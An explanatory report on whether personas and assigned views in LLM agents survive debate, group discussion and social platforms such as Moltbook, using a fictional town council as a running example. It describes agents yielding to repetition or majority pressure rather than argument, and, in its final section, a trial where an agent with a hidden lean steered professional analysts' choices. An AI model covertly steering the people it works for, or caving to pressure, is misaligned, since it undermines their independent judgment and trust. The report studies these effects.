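Operators who run their own models can also change the attention directly. Li and colleagues increased the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This worked better early in a conversation than repeating the whole system prompt before the user's messages. Repetition worked better later, but it took up much of the input. Applying either method more strongly lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Xiang found that boosting attention to an instruction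 also makes the model start to repeat the instruction in its answers.

Harwick's council could start by repeating the assistant's persona prompt at regular intervals, which needs no special access to the model. If it also monitored the conversations, it could send more specific corrections, such as "You have stopped mentioning the exemption for night workers". Before relying on either method, the council should test whether it keeps the assistant's stated position consistent, because Leins and colleagues measured only how a student behaved.

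## When one steered agent tries to change another's mind

Suppose the shopkeepers' association in Harwick sets up its own agent, instructs it to oppose the congestion charge, and has it negotiate with the council's assistant. Each agent's messages become part of the other's input. If the council's assistant changes its position, the other agent may have had better arguments, but an agent's answer can also change because of repetition, the label on the other agent, or the order in which the two spoke.

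### Trustworthiness and insistence

Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, measured how much a persona alone affects such an exchange. They paired an agent that had a persona with a default agent that had none, and gave each persona p two scores over N cases:

trustworthiness T(p) = (cases in which the default agent adopts p's position) / N

insistence I(p) = 1 − (cases in which p adopts the default agent's position) / N

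Trustworthiness here means only that another agent goes along with the persona, whether or not the persona is right.

Suppose two agents without personas disagree on 200 questions, and one adopts the other's answer in 80 of them. Trustworthiness is then 80/200, or 40%, and insistence is 1 − 80/200, or 60%. One agent then takes on the persona of a transport planner. If the other agent now adopts the planner's answer in 90 cases, the planner's trustworthiness rises to 45%. If the planner adopts the other agent's answer in 70 cases, its insistence rises to 65%.

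The researchers used 455 graduate-level science questions and 854 disputed claims, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The personas were one-line descriptions of a gender or a race, and each agent could see the other's. The models had generated all the opening statements in advance, so an agent presented the same text whatever its persona, and each persona argued both sides.

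On average, a persona raised or lowered trustworthiness by 5.3 percentage points and insistence by 4.3. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring personas averaged 6.7 points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence. On the disputed claims, the gap was statistically significant in all three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3).

The default agent adopted the White persona's position less often than that of any other race, in every model and on both tasks. Among the genders, it adopted the male persona's position least often in four of six comparisons. Li and colleagues liken this to public distrust of elites, though developers training models against prejudice could also explain it. They also describe these personas as less insistent, but the personas' scores are mixed. For example, Gemini's White persona kept its position least often on the science questions and most often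 on the disputed claims.

In the single-round tests on disputed claims, the agent under persuasion had to state its stance without giving reasons. The researchers added this restriction because Gemini and DeepSeek otherwise hardly ever changed their stance in the first round. The restriction made the models much easier to persuade, so those tests overstate how often an agent would change its stance in an ordinary exchange.

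The differences between personas persisted in longer exchanges. After five rounds, Black personas persuaded White ones more often than the reverse, by nearly 10 points in GPT-4o and Gemini and by 24 in DeepSeek. With more persuaders, Gemini's gap grew to 27 points.

These results concern demographic labels. They don't show whether an agent labelled "senior transport planner" would be more persuasive than one labelled "shopkeeper", or whether an agent with a stated conviction would insist on it more.

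### Agents that share a persona

When both agents had personas, they tended to give way more often to an agent that shared their persona. On the disputed claims, the rate for matching personas was 3 to 12 points above the average for all pairs. On the science questions, the difference was usually small, and in one comparison it was reversed.

All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. Later studies tested this in-group effect with other designs. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed an agent two peers that argued for different wrong answers. Only one peer had a persona similar to the agent's own. The agents adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the gap widened as the difference in similarity grew. Removing the persona descriptions but keeping the answers shrank the gap towards zero. Telling the agents to ignore identity and judge only the logic also reduced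 it. But two of the three models were again GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so this is weak evidence about current models.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even when the groups were just called blue and green, a meaningless division, the models adopted the other colour's answer only 4.2% of the time.

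When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step first, the figure for unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and most of the group differences were no longer statistically significant. The in-group effect may be weaker in agents that reason before they answer. However, Soffer and colleagues used questions with one correct answer, and an agent arguing about a congestion charge can't check its position the same way.

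### What the prompt controls and what the speaking order controls

An operator can also influence an exchange by setting the agents' goals and speaking order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) varied both in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to debate 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had no personas. In each round, they had to blame the person who wrote the post, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

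In one version, the models answered simultaneously and saw each other's verdicts only after the round. Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 changed its own in 3.1%. In debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41.2%.

When the models spoke in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed at once in nearly 90% of the debates, compared with 66% when the two answered simultaneously. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed at once in only about 40%, so Claude agreed less often when it could see GPT-4.1's verdict.

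The researchers then fitted a statistical model to separate a tendency to repeat one's own verdict from a tendency to follow others. The odds that GPT-4.1 would give a particular verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and were multiplied by 9.2 for each agent that had already given it in the current round. For Claude, the figures were 4.4 and 1.03, so it hardly followed earlier speakers in the same round. GPT-4.1 seems to have been easy to influence before it had given a verdict and hard to influence afterwards, so an operator trying to persuade a model like that would want its own agent to speak first.

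To test the effect of goals, the researchers changed one part of the system prompt. The original version instructed the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch just to reach consensus. A "balanced" version gave consensus and correctness equal weight, and an adversarial one instructed each model to focus on convincing the other. The table shows how often the models still disagreed after four rounds of simultaneous debate.

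| Debate | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

Under the balanced prompt, every model changed its verdict more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose the most, though it remained the least flexible of the three. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not rise, but in their own figures it rose in two of the three pairs. Under the adversarial prompt, the models changed their verdicts less and reached agreement less often. Deleting the goals made no difference to how often the models changed their verdicts, so they would probably have behaved as originally instructed even without the instruction.

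A change of verdict doesn't always bring two agents closer to agreement. In further debates, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model, but 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement.

In these debates, the prompt mainly affected how readily the models gave way, while the speaking order strongly affected which one did. The researchers varied the goals only in simultaneous debates, so it is unknown whether an instruction to hold firm would have stopped GPT-4.1 from following the first speaker. They also chose models that don't reason before answering, and newer models may behave differently.

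### Where two models end up when left talking

Debates that stop once the agents agree don't show what happens if they keep talking. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The system prompts gave the two agents opposing convictions. For example, one agent was assigned the view that tuition-free college would reduce student debt, and the other that it would waste public money.

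The researchers first paired each model with a copy of itself. They turned the replies into embeddings and subtracted the average for each topic, so the remaining differences came mostly from the model. The conversations started out alike, but each model's final replies ended up in their own region. The researchers call these regions attractors, meaning states that a changing system tends to settle into. The regions appeared whether the two copies were assigned opposite sides or a neutral role.

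The regions partly reflect the models' conversational habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on the conversation itself, while some other models praised their partner. A judge model rated agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and across the conversations the score rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones. The share of each message devoted to rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. Ko and Geiping also cite a more extreme case from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols.

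When two different models talked, each usually moved some way towards the region where its partner would have ended up with a copy of itself. The researchers measured this pull as

α = (m − s)·(t − s) / |t − s|²

Here s is where the model ends up after talking to a copy of itself, t is where its partner ends up after talking to its own copy, and m is where the model ends up after the two talk to each other. If s is at 0 on a line, t at 10 and m at 4, the pull is 0.4. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku the lowest, 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. The models also moved a good deal in other directions, so they didn't simply meet in the middle.

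Embeddings mix style with content, so the researchers also asked each agent to rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. When agents had no assigned sides, Grok also settled on the supportive half of the scale, and Claude Haiku settled on the opposing half. A one-sentence conviction like the one in Harwick's prompt may therefore last 20 turns in one model and fade in another. The researchers didn't test whether a fuller persona would last longer.

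Telling agents to debate may not help either. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, which found that instructions encouraging debate made agents' personas less stable.

### Giving way to an argument or to pressure

The council's assistant should give way to another agent's good arguments but not to mere repetition, just as it should with a resident. Readers often can't tell from a transcript whether argument or repetition changed an agent's position. In one of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, three models discussed who was to blame when a man didn't want to take his girlfriend to Disneyland. Gemini blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed nobody. In the third round Gemini blamed both people, and in the fourth it blamed nobody, each time referring to the other agents' points. Those points may have convinced it, or it may have changed its position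 because two agents kept disagreeing with it.

In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the values the two models appealed to overlapped 30% to 60% more by the end. This increase is consistent with real persuasion, but also with the models picking up each other's vocabulary.

Researchers can isolate social pressure by changing what is at stake for the agent while keeping the information the same. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt gave each model a preference and several colleagues who preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models switched more often when everyone would see their vote than when the ballot was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to whether the vote was public, but switched much more often when the vote would also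 count towards a later evaluation. Five of the six also switched more often when the colleagues had already seen the room, which is sensible because those colleagues knew more.

Some of what looks like social pressure doesn't require another agent. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six small open models answered a question, saw six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and answered again. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. The same claim in a corrupted log file had about as much effect as the lines with no speaker. These models were reacting largely to repeated text rather than to an argument or group pressure.

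*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how four small open models responded to the answers of six simulated peers, given without reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed with one another, and 62.9% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. Peers that all gave the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of mistakes that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the difference is probably because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder.

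None of these three experiments included a real argument, so they can't show how well models respond to one. *From Single to Societal* did include arguments but kept them the same, which isolates the effect of the persona. Testing the effect of the argument itself requires varying its quality, which *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* did indirectly by changing the persuading model. The strongest and weakest persuaders differed in success by only 6.3 points when the model being persuaded began neutral, but the quality of the arguments mattered more when it already held a position. An agent with a definite view may therefore be more selective about what changes its mind, although this might not hold if an operator assigned the view.

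Even then, a model may respond to features that make an argument look good. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasive arguments with what had persuaded people. The models gave more weight than people did to closeness to the topic and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

Harwick's council could combine these methods. It would return to the point just before its assistant changed its position and replay the exchange many times with different final messages:

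1. Ask the assistant to reconsider, and add nothing else.
2. State the opposing conclusion without a speaker or a reason.
3. Attribute the same conclusion to the shopkeepers' agent.
4. Add that agent's actual argument.
5. Replace the argument with a faulty one of the same length and tone.

Suppose the assistant changes its position in 10, 30, 35, 75 and 40 out of 100 replays. Naming the speaker raises the count from 30 for the bare claim to 35, and adding the real argument raises it to 75. Adding the faulty argument instead raises it only to 40, so the assistant is mostly responding to the quality of the reasons. If the faulty argument also produced 75 changes, the assistant would be giving way to anything that sounded like an argument.

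## What happens to assigned views in groups of agents

Harwick's council could run ten agents instead of one. They could play residents, such as a nurse, a shop owner and a retiree, to show what objections to expect, or they could form a panel whose members each judge a proposal. Both uses require the agents to keep different views. Experiments on pairs of agents measured how persuasive and how stubborn each persona was, but with a group the council also needs to know how much the views still differ at the end. Researchers call the loss of this variety homogenization.

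### Why a discussion needs a solo run

Agents' views can become more alike even if the agents never talk. In an invented example, four agents receive opening positions on the charge, on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). All four run on the same model, which mildly favours the charge when it has no assigned view.

| Agent | Opening position | After ten rounds alone | After ten rounds of discussion |
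|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shop owner | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Nurse | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Teacher | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Variance | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean, so it is zero when everyone agrees. Half of it disappears when the agents merely restate their views with nobody to persuade them, because the model drifts back towards its default. That leaves 0.3125, while 0.0625 remains after a discussion, so the discussion accounts only for the difference of 0.25. Comparing only the opening positions with the end of the discussion would wrongly attribute the full 90% drop in variance to the discussion.

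Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured this extra loss by pairing every discussion with a solo run of the same agents. Each discussion had 25 agents, all running on the same small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). An agent's persona had three parts:

- a role, such as a retiree who thinks about energy bills
- a disposition, which was firm for 13 agents and open for 12 (firm agents got an extra sentence saying that, like people, they more readily believe information that supports their views)
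- an opening stance on a seven-step scale, with 12 agents on each side and one neutral

The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether a country's politics should move left. In the first round, each agent wrote two or three sentences defending its opening stance. In each of the next nine rounds, it answered again after seeing its own last message and those of its neighbours in the network, but not the neighbours' roles or stances. The solo run began with the same first-round messages, but from then on each agent saw only its own.

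Another model, Gemma 2 9B, rated each message on the scale without access to the persona. Its rating matched a human reader's 62% of the time and was within one step of it 93% of the time.

### What discussion added

Agents working alone lost 44% of the variance in their views on average, while agents in discussion lost between 70% and 86%, depending on the network. In 98 of 108 runs, the groups ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. On average, a little over half of the variance lost in groups would have disappeared even without discussion.

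Part of the loss among solo agents may come from a change in the prompt rather than a return to the model's default. Nearly all of the loss came in the second round, and only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance. Without that instruction, some agents may simply have written more mildly. Fadel and colleagues also didn't measure what the models say about these topics without a persona.

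In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still took a side ended up on the same one, and in 21 of those runs all 25 agents held the same extreme position. The groups didn't settle on a compromise, since averaging one another's views would have left evenly split groups near neutral. Agents working alone, by contrast, usually became more moderate.

The topic made little difference to the average extra loss, which was between 0.20 and 0.22 for all four topics, based on the run-by-run figures. It may have had more effect on how discussions ended. All nine runs that Fadel and colleagues classed as still diverse were about abortion or climate policy. Six of the ten runs in which discussion caused no extra loss were about the direction of a country's politics.

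The effect of disposition is unknown because the researchers didn't separate the firm agents' results from the open agents'. They cite earlier work in which a similar confirmation-bias instruction split groups of agents into camps. In this study, the groups converged even though more than half of the agents had a confirmation-bias instruction.

When every agent read every other agent's messages, the final variance averaged 0.075. When each agent read messages from about six others, it averaged 0.165 in a ring with a few shortcuts and 0.097 in a network of two loosely linked blocks. Only the difference between the fully connected network and the ring was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers measured variance from the stances the agents themselves declared.

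These models are small and date from 2024. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) used a similar control with five larger models, most of them newer, and strongly committed personas. Without discussion, every agent from all five models stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents held their sides. In another test, GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart when left alone. An operator can't assume that a newer model will keep a group diverse, or that agents' views always become less varied when they drift without discussion.

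### How long delaying strategies work

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of slowing the convergence. With Private Anchor, each agent wrote a private answer before its public one, and the prompt told it to rely on its own view. Order-balanced debate sorted the neighbours' arguments by side and brought back arguments for a side that had nearly vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the sides in opposite orders, and normally changed its stance only if both answers moved in the same direction. If its stance hadn't changed for two rounds, it also had to answer a devil's advocate. With role grounding, each agent first wrote an observation from its own role and could not give other agents' agreement as a reason.

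| Method | Runs with more variance than in ordinary discussion | Average final variance | Average round by which half the variance was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | – | 0.113 | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public answers) | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.9 |
| Role grounding | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.6 |
| Order-balanced debate | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 4.0 |

Each method delayed the halving of variance by about one round. The averages somewhat understate the delay because they leave out runs in which the variance never halved. There were 17 to 24 such runs with each method and three without any method. Even the best method left less variance than the 0.324 that remained when agents worked alone. Under Private Anchor, the agents' private answers converged about as fast as answers in ordinary discussion.

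Order-balanced debate was the only method whose advantage didn't shrink by the tenth round, but it also made the groups more moderate. The model that scored the stances also helped decide when an agent could change its stance, so the scores aren't an independent check. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the arguments, so a method that preserves variety might do so just by making agents ignore good reasons.

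### More detail in the persona

An operator might try to get more variety by writing richer personas. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this on seven chat models, using 100 open-ended questions from real users. The agents ranged from having no persona to having a profile with a 150-word life story. Each agent answered once, answered and then responded to two neutral follow-up questions, or joined four others in a three-round discussion.

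A model then extracted each opinion from the answers, and software grouped those with similar meanings. The table shows the average number of groups across the six models with complete results. The figures are comparable only within a column, because the three formats produced different amounts of text.

| Persona | Single answer | Repeated questioning | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 120 | 90 |
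| Occupation only | 107 | 217 | 106 |
| Plus name, age, race, gender and location | 104 | 203 | 94 |
| Plus education, income, marital status, religion and politics | 105 | 207 | 99 |
| Plus a life story | 108 | 216 | 102 |

A single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced nearly all of the gain. Adding basic demographic details reduced variety in several models, perhaps because a fuller description leads the model towards a stereotype. Human readers judged the occupation-only answers to be broader somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

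Adding more personas worked better than describing each one in more detail. When Yao split 20 detailed personas into groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, raising the randomness of its word choice and listing demographic terms in the prompt had almost no effect. Giving each answer a personality label, such as "analytical and cautious", produced about 37% of the gain from assigning an occupation.

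Yao found more variety in discussions than in single answers. Despite the apparent conflict, this and Fadel and colleagues' finding can both hold, because a group can raise many considerations and still finish on one side. Yao counted every opinion voiced in all three rounds, including the first, which the agents wrote independently, whereas Fadel and colleagues measured where the agents stood at the end.

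Repeated questioning also serves as a rough control for discussion, since each agent answers several times without seeing what other agents say. On average across models, the fullest persona increased the number of kinds of opinion by 82% under repeated questioning but by only 15% in discussion. Talking to other agents seems to have removed much of the variety that the personas added.

### Which agents accommodate others

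A fall in variance doesn't show whether agents abandoned their views or only softened them. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate 30 residents arguing about a waste incinerator. Ten began as environmental advocates (7 on a seven-point scale), ten as neutral (4) and ten as supporters of economic growth (1). In some versions, a newcomer made rational or emotional appeals for one side.

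After a newcomer made an emotional appeal for the economy, the researchers interviewed all 30 agents from one run. Nine of the ten environmental advocates and all ten growth supporters had shifted their stance, but only one neutral resident had. Eight of the advocates lowered their stance rating from 7 to 6, acknowledged the need for jobs and rated their trust in the newcomer 3 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues call this selective stance accommodation, because the agents accepted part of an argument from someone they distrusted but stayed on their original side.

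Agents that start at 1 or 7, the ends of the scale, can only move inward, so the growth supporters moved away from an appeal that favoured their own side. The shifts may partly reflect GPT-4o's tendency to soften extreme positions, and the study's controls support this. With no newcomer and no conversation between residents, the agents still ended an average of 0.84 points from their assigned stance, compared with 0.97 when they talked among themselves. The neutral residents drifted towards the environmental side in both versions.

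How far agents moved also depended on the model. In the interviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had moved by at most 0.2 points on average, while Llama 3.1 8B agents had moved by about 2 points.

Zhang and colleagues also followed ten agents in a simulated café for 75 steps to see how their patterns of conversation changed. Mason, who worked there, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps but 25 in the last 25, more than any other pair. They kept proposing ways for the group to work together, though Jonas objected that too much structure could get in the way, so frequent contact isn't evidence of agreement. But this was a single run, and the researchers had introduced a confrontation just before the partnership formed.

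### Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, researchers can observe agents set up by thousands of people. Owners typically describe an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, and software prompts the agent every few hours to read, post and comment. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the owner determines what the agent believes and which topics it discusses, though some owners give it a lot of freedom.

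People may also tell an agent to post something at a particular moment. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how common this was from the timing of posts, because an agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person had probably intervened. The rest were unclear. None of six viral phenomena, such as agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

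These percentages count agents rather than posts, so they don't show how much of the content people dictated. Timing is also indirect evidence. Li found no link between irregular posting and content that looked promotional or prompted. An agent that posts at regular intervals is also still following a persona that somebody wrote.

The persona file affects how an agent writes. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied one part of the set-up at a time. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per message, and one told to explain things averaged 261. An agent with a contrarian persona used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as an agent with default settings. Changing the model affected message length less, with averages from 92 to 216 words. Wilson and colleagues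 didn't measure the agents' opinions.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, came closest to measuring whether agents keep to their personas, by comparing the meaning of each agent's posts and comments with its stated persona. For agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. For 71% of the agents they tested, similarity also fell after the agent's most popular post.

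However, comparing content with a randomly chosen agent's persona gave a typical similarity of 0.491, so there was little match between agents' content and their own personas to begin with. Automated token-trading posts made up 57% of all posts in the dataset and may account for some of the fall in similarity. The measure also compares topics, so if an agent with a libertarian persona started defending high taxes, its posts could remain just as similar to its persona. None of these Moltbook studies measured whether agents kept the views their owners had assigned.

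Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook agents become more alike. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (February 2026) found that agents stayed varied and hardly adapted to the agents they talked to. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) used almost five months of data and found that individual agents covered a narrower range of subjects and ideas as the weeks passed, while the similarity between agents grew only slightly. This narrowing could easily happen without influence from other agents, and Moltbook has no runs of agents on their own to rule that out.

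Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners to find out why some agents stayed varied. Owners of the more varied agents tended to supply wide-ranging material and to change it when the output became repetitive. One warned, "A narrow seed gives you a monoculture." In a survey of 53 owners, how often they intervened made no clear difference to how varied their agents stayed.

### Why do the views converge?

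Agents' views could converge because the agents share a model with its own default view, because they conform to one another, because training has made them agreeable, or because the discussion prompt encourages agreement.

Running an agent alone shows how much its views drift without discussion, including any return to the model's default view. In Fadel and colleagues' small models, this drift accounted for a large part of the loss of assigned views. Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides only in discussion, so a return to default that happens without peers can't explain their behaviour. A default could still matter within a discussion, for example by making a few agents change sides early, so that the others then face a majority. Mixing models with different defaults in one group would help to test this.

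The extra loss in a group shows that other agents' messages matter, but it doesn't show why. The agents may have been persuaded by good arguments, yielded to a majority or reacted to repeated text. The small models in Hu and Qu's experiment reacted to repeated text even when it had no named speaker. Soffer and colleagues found that each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it, so models may also conform on political questions.

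*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted a standard formula to agents' discussions:

new view = s × (weighted average of the group's current views) + (1 − s) × opening view

The average s was above 0.8 for every model, so an agent's opening view had less than a fifth of the weight. The agents influenced each other strongly, but averaging can't explain why 21 of Fadel and colleagues' groups ended at an extreme. Averaging never moves a group beyond its members' views, and it would have brought those balanced groups near the middle.

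*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested the effect of prompt wording in groups where 80% of agents privately opposed the apparent consensus. The original prompt told dissenting agents what the group seemed to think and gave them the goal of fitting in. When both parts were removed, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% across eight models. When asked privately afterwards, agents gave estimates of how many others disagreed that were 14 to 38 percentage points too low.

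Yao changed only the instruction for the later rounds of a discussion. Telling agents to seek agreement reduced the average distance between their opinions from 0.723 to 0.690, so wording can increase convergence. The distance was 0.716 when agents were told to seek disagreement and 0.680 when they were asked for viewpoints nobody had raised. Agents produced more opinions under all three instructions than under the neutral one, but these were mostly variations on points already made.

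Trained agreeableness is the hardest explanation to test, because it may cause conformity but would also look the same as conformity. *DEBATE* (2025) found that private opinions converged more in groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents than in groups of people (−0.34 compared with −0.10, where a more negative number means more convergence). Further fine-tuning changed the agents' score to −0.06. Training can therefore remove all of the excess convergence, but this doesn't prove that training in agreeableness caused it.

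*Form Without Function* (2026) offers weaker evidence from Moltbook, where changes to the platform's instructions altered how much agents posted but not their flattering tone. A direct test would run the same discussion with a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, but none of these studies did that.

### Panels that are supposed to be independent

If Harwick's council asks ten agents to judge a proposal, it may treat nine votes in favour as nine pieces of evidence. How much they are worth depends on how closely the agents' errors are related. When every pair of agents has the same correlation r, a panel of n agents carries as much information as this many independent ones:

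n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the council would get the equivalent of about 1.8 independent opinions.

The council should therefore collect each agent's judgement before the agents read one another's. In Fadel and colleagues' discussions, 62% to 69% of the total fall in variance happened by the second round. The researchers recommend treating anything said after the first round as an argument to consider rather than another vote. Limiting the number of rounds would also help, since the delaying methods are useful only if the discussion ends before the views converge.

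Answers collected separately from one model still reflect that model's defaults. Using several models may help, but only partly. Fadel and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models that found models, especially the more accurate ones, gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. If the council wants a wide range of objections rather than a verdict, it could give each agent a different occupation and combine separate interviews with a group discussion. Yao found that about half of the kinds of opinion in each format were missing from the other, even after allowing for chance.

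Training a view into each agent, as researchers did with the Flemish party agents, might preserve disagreement better than prompting, though nobody has compared the two in a group. But disagreement an operator assigned isn't independent evidence either. If the council tells five agents to support the charge and five to oppose it, a tied vote shows only that the agents followed their prompts.

Fadel and colleagues showed that agents' views become less independent, but they could not tell whether panels make worse decisions as a result, because their questions had no correct answers. On a question with a checkable answer, some convergence would be welcome if the agents had been persuaded by the better argument. The council could test its panel on past proposals whose outcomes it knows, comparing the agents' separate first answers with their verdict after discussion.

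## How an agent's assigned lean affects the people who work with it

Many agents work with a person who has the final say. An analyst at Harwick's council might study the congestion-charge trial with a coding agent and then sign the report. People usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). If they are right, a lean in the agent's prompt should do little harm.

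*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports a randomised trial in which fifty professional analysts worked with an agent that had a hidden lean. The analysts mostly made the choices the agent favoured.

### The farm study

The analysts all worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused an outcome. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4% but didn't say how to measure it.

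Each analyst worked with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had to deliver an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour.

A Chinese news article on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes the hidden system prompt. The prompt instructed the agent to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the work reached the relevant decision and make the strongest case the data allowed. It prohibited lying, inventing data and hiding unwelcome results, and it allowed the agent to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position.

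One of the decisions was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. Suppose a farm used to harvest 100 tonnes for $50,000, and after joining the service it harvests 105 tonnes from the same land for $51,000. Its yield per hectare has risen by 5%, which meets the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar has risen by only 2.9% (1.05 / 1.02 = 1.029), which falls below it.

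An agent assigned to favour yield per hectare could argue that fertiliser prices change for reasons unrelated to the advice. An agent assigned to favour yield per dollar could argue that a farm gains little from a larger crop if it has to spend more on fertiliser to grow it. Both arguments are reasonable, but each analyst's agent argued only one side. It rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

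### How often the analysts followed the agent

Across the four decisions, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip determined which side it took. The options below come from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the percentages come from 新智元.

| Decision | Options | Took the agent's side |
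|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences), or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The researchers' main measure was the flip rate. This is the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus the share who chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. If the coin assigns each side equally often, the two figures are related by

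agreement = 50% + (flip rate / 2)

so a flip rate of 72 points gives 86% agreement.

In 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude wrote the code for the plan, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

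### The effect on the recommendation

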